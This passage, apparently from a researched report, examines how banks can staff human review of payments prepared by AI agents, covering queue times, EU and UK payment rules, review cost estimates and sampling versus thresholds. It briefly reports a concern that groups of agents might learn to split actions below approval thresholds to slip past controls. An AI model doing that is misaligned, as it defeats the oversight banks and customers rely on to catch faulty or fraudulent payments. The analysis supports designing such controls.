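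The formula assumes that payments arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, and that any free reviewer can take the next payment in line. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be about half as long.

AI agents are likely to violate the assumption about arrivals because they can prepare work in batches. If the agent submits its 30 payments together at the start of each hour, four reviewers taking exactly six minutes per payment will start the last two after 42 minutes. The average wait rises to about 20 minutes, though the hourly workload hasn't changed. The bank can have the agent submit payments as it prepares them, or record arrival times for a few weeks and simulate the queue.

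### The load from a second approval

If every payment needs two approvals, there are 60 reviews an hour, enough to keep six reviewers constantly busy. Six reviewers can't keep up, just as three couldn't with one approval, because they have no spare time to clear a backlog. With eight, each review waits 64 seconds on average, and a payment takes about 14 minutes from submission to release, compared with nine minutes for one approval with four reviewers. Keeping eight reviewers on duty instead of four requires 42 employees instead of 21, which costs another £1.4 million a year.

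That result assumes all eight people share one queue. If the bank keeps separate teams of four for the first and second approvals, a payment waits about three minutes in each queue and takes 18 minutes in total. A shared queue is faster, but the software has to stop anyone from approving the same payment twice.

The two reviewers could instead work at the same time, which shortens the delay and stops the second from seeing the first's decision. But it wastes some work, because the second also checks payments that the first rejects.

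Requiring a second approval for one payment in ten adds only three reviews an hour, but it raises the average wait from 3 minutes to 5.5 because the four reviewers had little spare time. A bank that lowers its loss threshold for a second approval should recalculate the waiting time as well as the cost of the extra reviews.

### Ten seconds in the EU

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886* requires money sent by instant payment in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's balance. A six-minute review takes 36 times as long as the ten-second limit, even if a reviewer is available immediately.

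For sanctions checks, banks used to compare the payer and recipient of each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. According to the regulation's preamble, this flagged a very high number of transfers, and the large majority turned out to be false alarms. Banks couldn't investigate the flagged transfers in time, so they rejected them.

The regulation solved this by moving the check out of the payment process. Banks must now compare their own customers with the lists at least once a day and immediately after any change to the lists, and they may not repeat that check during an instant payment. Staff can therefore investigate a possible match without holding up a payment. The change doesn't affect checks for money laundering or other kinds of sanctions.

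The ten-second limit applies to banks and other payment firms, not to a company's own approvals. If the £480,000 steel payment were in euros, the building company's finance manager and treasurer could take a day to approve it and then send it instantly. The bank also has more time if the customer schedules the payment. If an order arrives at 2 p.m. and the bank and customer agree that the payment will leave at 4 p.m., the ten seconds start at 4 p.m., so the bank has two hours to review the order.

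The bank must also check, free of charge, that the recipient's name matches the account before the payer authorises the transfer. Business customers can opt out when they submit many payments as a package. A company whose AI agent prepares such packages should think carefully before opting out, because it would lose a check that takes almost no staff time.

Customers can set their own limit on instant payments, and the bank must refuse anything above it. This works as a hard limit on the agent if the agent can't change it. It gives less protection against a scammer on the phone, because the customer can raise the limit at any time before placing the order.

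### Four business days in the UK

UK law gives reviewers more time when they suspect fraud. A payment firm must normally credit the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets it delay until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but only for as long as it needs to make enquiries. People often call this a 72-hour hold, but weekends don't count, so the firm could hold a payment ordered on a Thursday until the following Wednesday.

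The firm can use those days only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody other than the payer has committed fraud or acted dishonestly, so a long queue doesn't justify a delay. The firm must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. The rule covers payments in sterling within the UK, except those the recipient starts.

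A bank needs enough staff to examine each alert by the end of the next business day, though it can finish its enquiries later. Software can stop a payment at 2 a.m. and a reviewer can examine it in the morning, so this review does not require a night shift.

A hold can be expensive for an honest customer. The bank must cover any charges and interest that result from the delay, such as a supplier's £500 late fee, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. But if the customer misses a rise in share prices, the bank owes nothing for the lost profit, according to the government's explanatory memorandum as reproduced by Better Regulation. The compensation a bank pays is therefore less than the harm its false alarms cause.

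### What can wait for a reviewer

The bank can avoid paying for round-the-clock reviewers by sorting actions according to when a person can still make a difference:

| Action | Best time for review | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or changing a payee | Before any payment is due | Little, if the bank starts early |
| Instant payment in euros | Before the bank receives the order, or before its scheduled time | The bank cannot review it afterwards in time to stop it |
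| UK payment with signs of fraud | During a hold | Charges, interest and inconvenience |
| Small payment to an established supplier | Afterwards | The bank may have to recover an error from the next invoice |
| Block on a gambler's deposits | After the software has imposed it | A wrongly blocked customer loses an evening's play |
| Gambler's withdrawal | While the money is in a balance he can't bet with | A winner waits for his money |
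| Suspicious activity report in the US | Within 30 days of detecting the activity | Little, if the firm has already stopped any urgent payment |

Payee changes are the best candidates for early review because one confirmed account number can be used for years of payments. Later review suits only payments that the bank can still recover, so even a small payment to a new account abroad may be unsuitable.

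### Measured review costs

Banks and governments publish little about what reviewers cost. One example is the UK government's assessment of the fraud hold. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that examines the government's cost estimates, summarised it in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Treasury estimated that 0.04% to 0.24% of payments, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million, raise a potential fraud alert. The figures came from the trade association UK Finance. An earlier version gave 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

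The Treasury's best estimate is equivalent to alerts on 0.12% of payments. At that rate, a bank that sends a million payments a day would get 1,200 alerts a day. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 120 hours a day, which over a year is the working time of about 26 employees. The Treasury's full range implies 9 to 52 employees, so a bank would do better to count its own alerts before hiring.

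The assessment put the hold's net benefit at £87.7 million, nearly all of it from banks reimbursing fewer scam victims. That total doesn't include banks' costs for new software or for contacting customers, because the Treasury couldn't estimate them reliably. It also leaves out losses to honest customers whose payments a bank delays. The RPC accepted this partly because banks can choose whether to use the hold and would do so only if it saved them money. That argument is reasonable for banks' costs, but it doesn't show that customers benefit.

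No official evaluation has filled the gap. The RPC rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak. In June 2026, a minister said in a written answer to Parliament that the Treasury does not collect data on the hold's effectiveness (Blake, 2026, *Payments*).

Two estimates of the time a suspicious activity report takes in the United States differ by a factor of more than ten. One comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, which puts the average at 1.98 hours per report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024), FinCEN multiplied this by the 4.37 million reports that firms filed in 2022 to get 8.65 million hours, or $326.8 million at $37.79 an hour.

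SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* cites a survey by the bank lobby group BPI, which found that banks spend 21.41 hours on each report. SIFMA is also a trade association, and both groups want lighter reporting rules, so they have an interest in a high number.

The two figures cover different work. FinCEN's figure includes writing the report and deciding whether a case that staff have already escalated deserves one. It excludes running the monitoring system, reviewing the initial alerts and turning them into cases, as Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report* explains. If staff review 20 alerts for each report, 19 of them false, and spend 30 minutes on each alert, the review takes ten hours. Halving the number of false alerts would save nearly five hours, more than twice FinCEN's estimate for the report.

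A bank that files 1,000 reports a year would need about one employee by FinCEN's estimate and about 13 by BPI's. The larger number is probably the better starting point for a staffing budget, because somebody has to review the alerts. But neither average may fit a particular bank. In FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), ten firms accounted for nearly half of all reports in 2019, while 56% of firms filed fewer than ten each. FinCEN also estimated the effort from features such as report length and the number of suspects, rather than timing employees.

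Measurements of people supervising AI agents at financial firms are even rarer. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Zafin, which makes software for banks. Zafin used its own AI platform to handle 49 real requests for improvements to two of its products. People could review the work when a request came in, after the agent made a plan and after it produced a result. The agent could also stop and ask a question.

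People stepped in 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of two, so a few requests must have needed much more help than most. Zafin's staff estimated that the platform saved 53% of the effort, with savings of 38% for a complex pricing system and 76% for a simpler application for bank employees.

These figures come from a vendor's study of its own product, and all the authors work for the vendor. The developers estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and no comparison group did the same work by hand. The study also didn't measure how long each intervention took or how good the finished software was. It shows that people stayed involved, but a bank can't use it to calculate how many payment reviewers it needs.

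### The argument over a person at every step

Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, of the consultancy Deloitte, write that placing a person at every step of an AI agent's work "could defeat the purpose and negate efficiency gains". They also warn that employees may rubber-stamp decisions when there are many to review. They suggest human-on-the-loop supervision instead, in which other AI systems monitor the agents and pass doubtful cases to people. Deloitte advises banks on such projects, so it has a commercial interest in their going ahead.

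Requiring a person to approve every step can cause long delays. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps to prepare a payment, including opening the invoice, finding the order and checking the delivery. If each approval took an average wait of three minutes, the payment would spend 36 minutes in queues, not counting review time. Most of those approvals would prevent nothing, because steps like opening an invoice don't move money. Many easy approvals can also make people careless about the one that matters, as the falling catch rate of Claude Code's testers suggests.

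Liebau (2026) argues in *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?* that past some point, having a person do the whole job takes less work than checking what an agent did. Checking ten independent tasks is ten times the work of checking one, but if the tasks depend on each other, someone also has to check that each pair fits together. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. At a minute per task and per pair, checking ten connected tasks takes 55 minutes instead of ten.

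Liebau's argument is theoretical, and in practice many pairs need no check, but it explains why giving agents small, separate tasks helps. An agent that pays ten unrelated invoices is easy to supervise. An agent that sells an investment, exchanges the proceeds for dollars and uses them to pay a supplier may get each step right and still leave the company short of cash.

Others doubt that banks should remove people. Cécile De Sousa, chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, considers payments the most critical thing a bank does. TechRound, drawing on an article in *The Banker*, reports that she finds it hard to imagine relying completely on AI agents or even supervising "an army of agents".

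The stronger reason for caution is that the savings appear every month, while the losses may be rare and very large. Suppose four review posts cost £1.4 million a year, and working without them creates a 2% chance each year of losing £100 million, an average loss of £2 million a year. The reviewers are worth their cost if they would prevent every such loss. But a bank that dismissed them would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without the loss. Having saved £14 million, its managers would probably believe they had made the right decision.

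Ten years without a large loss is weak evidence that the risk is small. A bank with a 26% chance of a large loss each year would still have about a 5% chance of going ten years without one. Knight Capital was in business for years before one faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million in a morning.

This argument depends on how many faults the reviewers catch, though. In the example, they have to stop 70% of the £100 million faults to be worth £1.4 million. If they approve payments without reading them, the bank pays for the reviewers and still bears the risk. A hard limit of £20 million on any single payment might remove most of the risk for far less money, provided the agent couldn't reach £100 million through several payments.

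Sorting actions into approval tiers settles part of this disagreement. The hardest cases are the thousands of medium-sized payments for which one review costs a noticeable share of the expected loss. Whether reviewing them is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur and how often reviewers catch them, which few banks have measured.

### Cheaper ways to supervise

Better screening sends fewer false alarms to reviewers. If it cuts the 30 reviews an hour to 20, three reviewers can handle them with an average wait of 2.7 minutes, and the bank needs 16 employees instead of 21. Reviewers still need to check a sample of the payments the model passes, because some will be faulty. The bank should also count the model's running costs. Liebau argues that AI companies currently sell their services for less than they cost to run, so a saving that depends on today's prices may not last.

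Sampling works well for catching repeated faults. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 payments and reviewers check a random 10% of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one faulty payment reaches a reviewer. For a single faulty payment, the chance is 10%. A bank can therefore sample small payments but should review every large one. If 20 of the 30 payments an hour are small and reviewers check one in ten of those, they review 2 small payments and 10 large ones each hour. Two people can handle these 12 reviews with an average wait of 3.4 minutes.

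Goss and colleagues describe how agents could undermine both sampling and thresholds. A group of agents might learn to keep each action below the approval threshold, even though nobody told them to evade controls. Each action would look acceptable by itself. Cumulative limits across all the agents reduce this risk.

Pooling reviewers shortens waits without reducing the number of reviews. Suppose the bank has two reviewers for supplier payments and two for payroll, and each pair receives 15 payments an hour. Combining them into one team of four cuts the average wait from 7.7 minutes to three, because payments no longer queue for one pair while the other is idle. But a payroll specialist may not notice an odd steel invoice. The bank can train everyone for ordinary cases and send unusual ones to a specialist.

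With pre-approved payees, people confirm a supplier's account once, and later payments to it below a set amount need no individual approval. If this covers 18 of the 30 payments an hour, 12 still need individual approval. The risk is concentrated in the list of payees, so adding a payee needs the same checks as changing a supplier's bank details. The approval should also expire if the company hasn't paid the supplier for a year.

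| Change | Reviews an hour | Reviewers | Employees | Average wait | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 4 | 21 | 3 minutes | None |
| Better screening | 20 | 3 | 16 | 2.7 minutes | The model passes a fault |
| Sampling small payments | 12 | 2 | 11 | 3.4 minutes | A single fault escapes |
| Pre-approved payees | 12 | 2 | 11 | 3.4 minutes | A false account gets onto the list |
| Combining two teams of two | 30 | 4 | 21 | Falls from 7.7 to 3 minutes | Reviewers know less about each case |

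The bank can't add these savings together, because a payment to a familiar supplier may also be one that better screening would have passed. The remaining cases will also be harder. If removing the easy payments raises the average review from six minutes to nine, two people handling 12 reviews an hour between them will be busy 90% of the time, and the average wait will rise from 3.4 minutes to 38. The bank should therefore keep the existing posts for the first month or two and time the remaining reviews before deciding how many reviewers it can do without.
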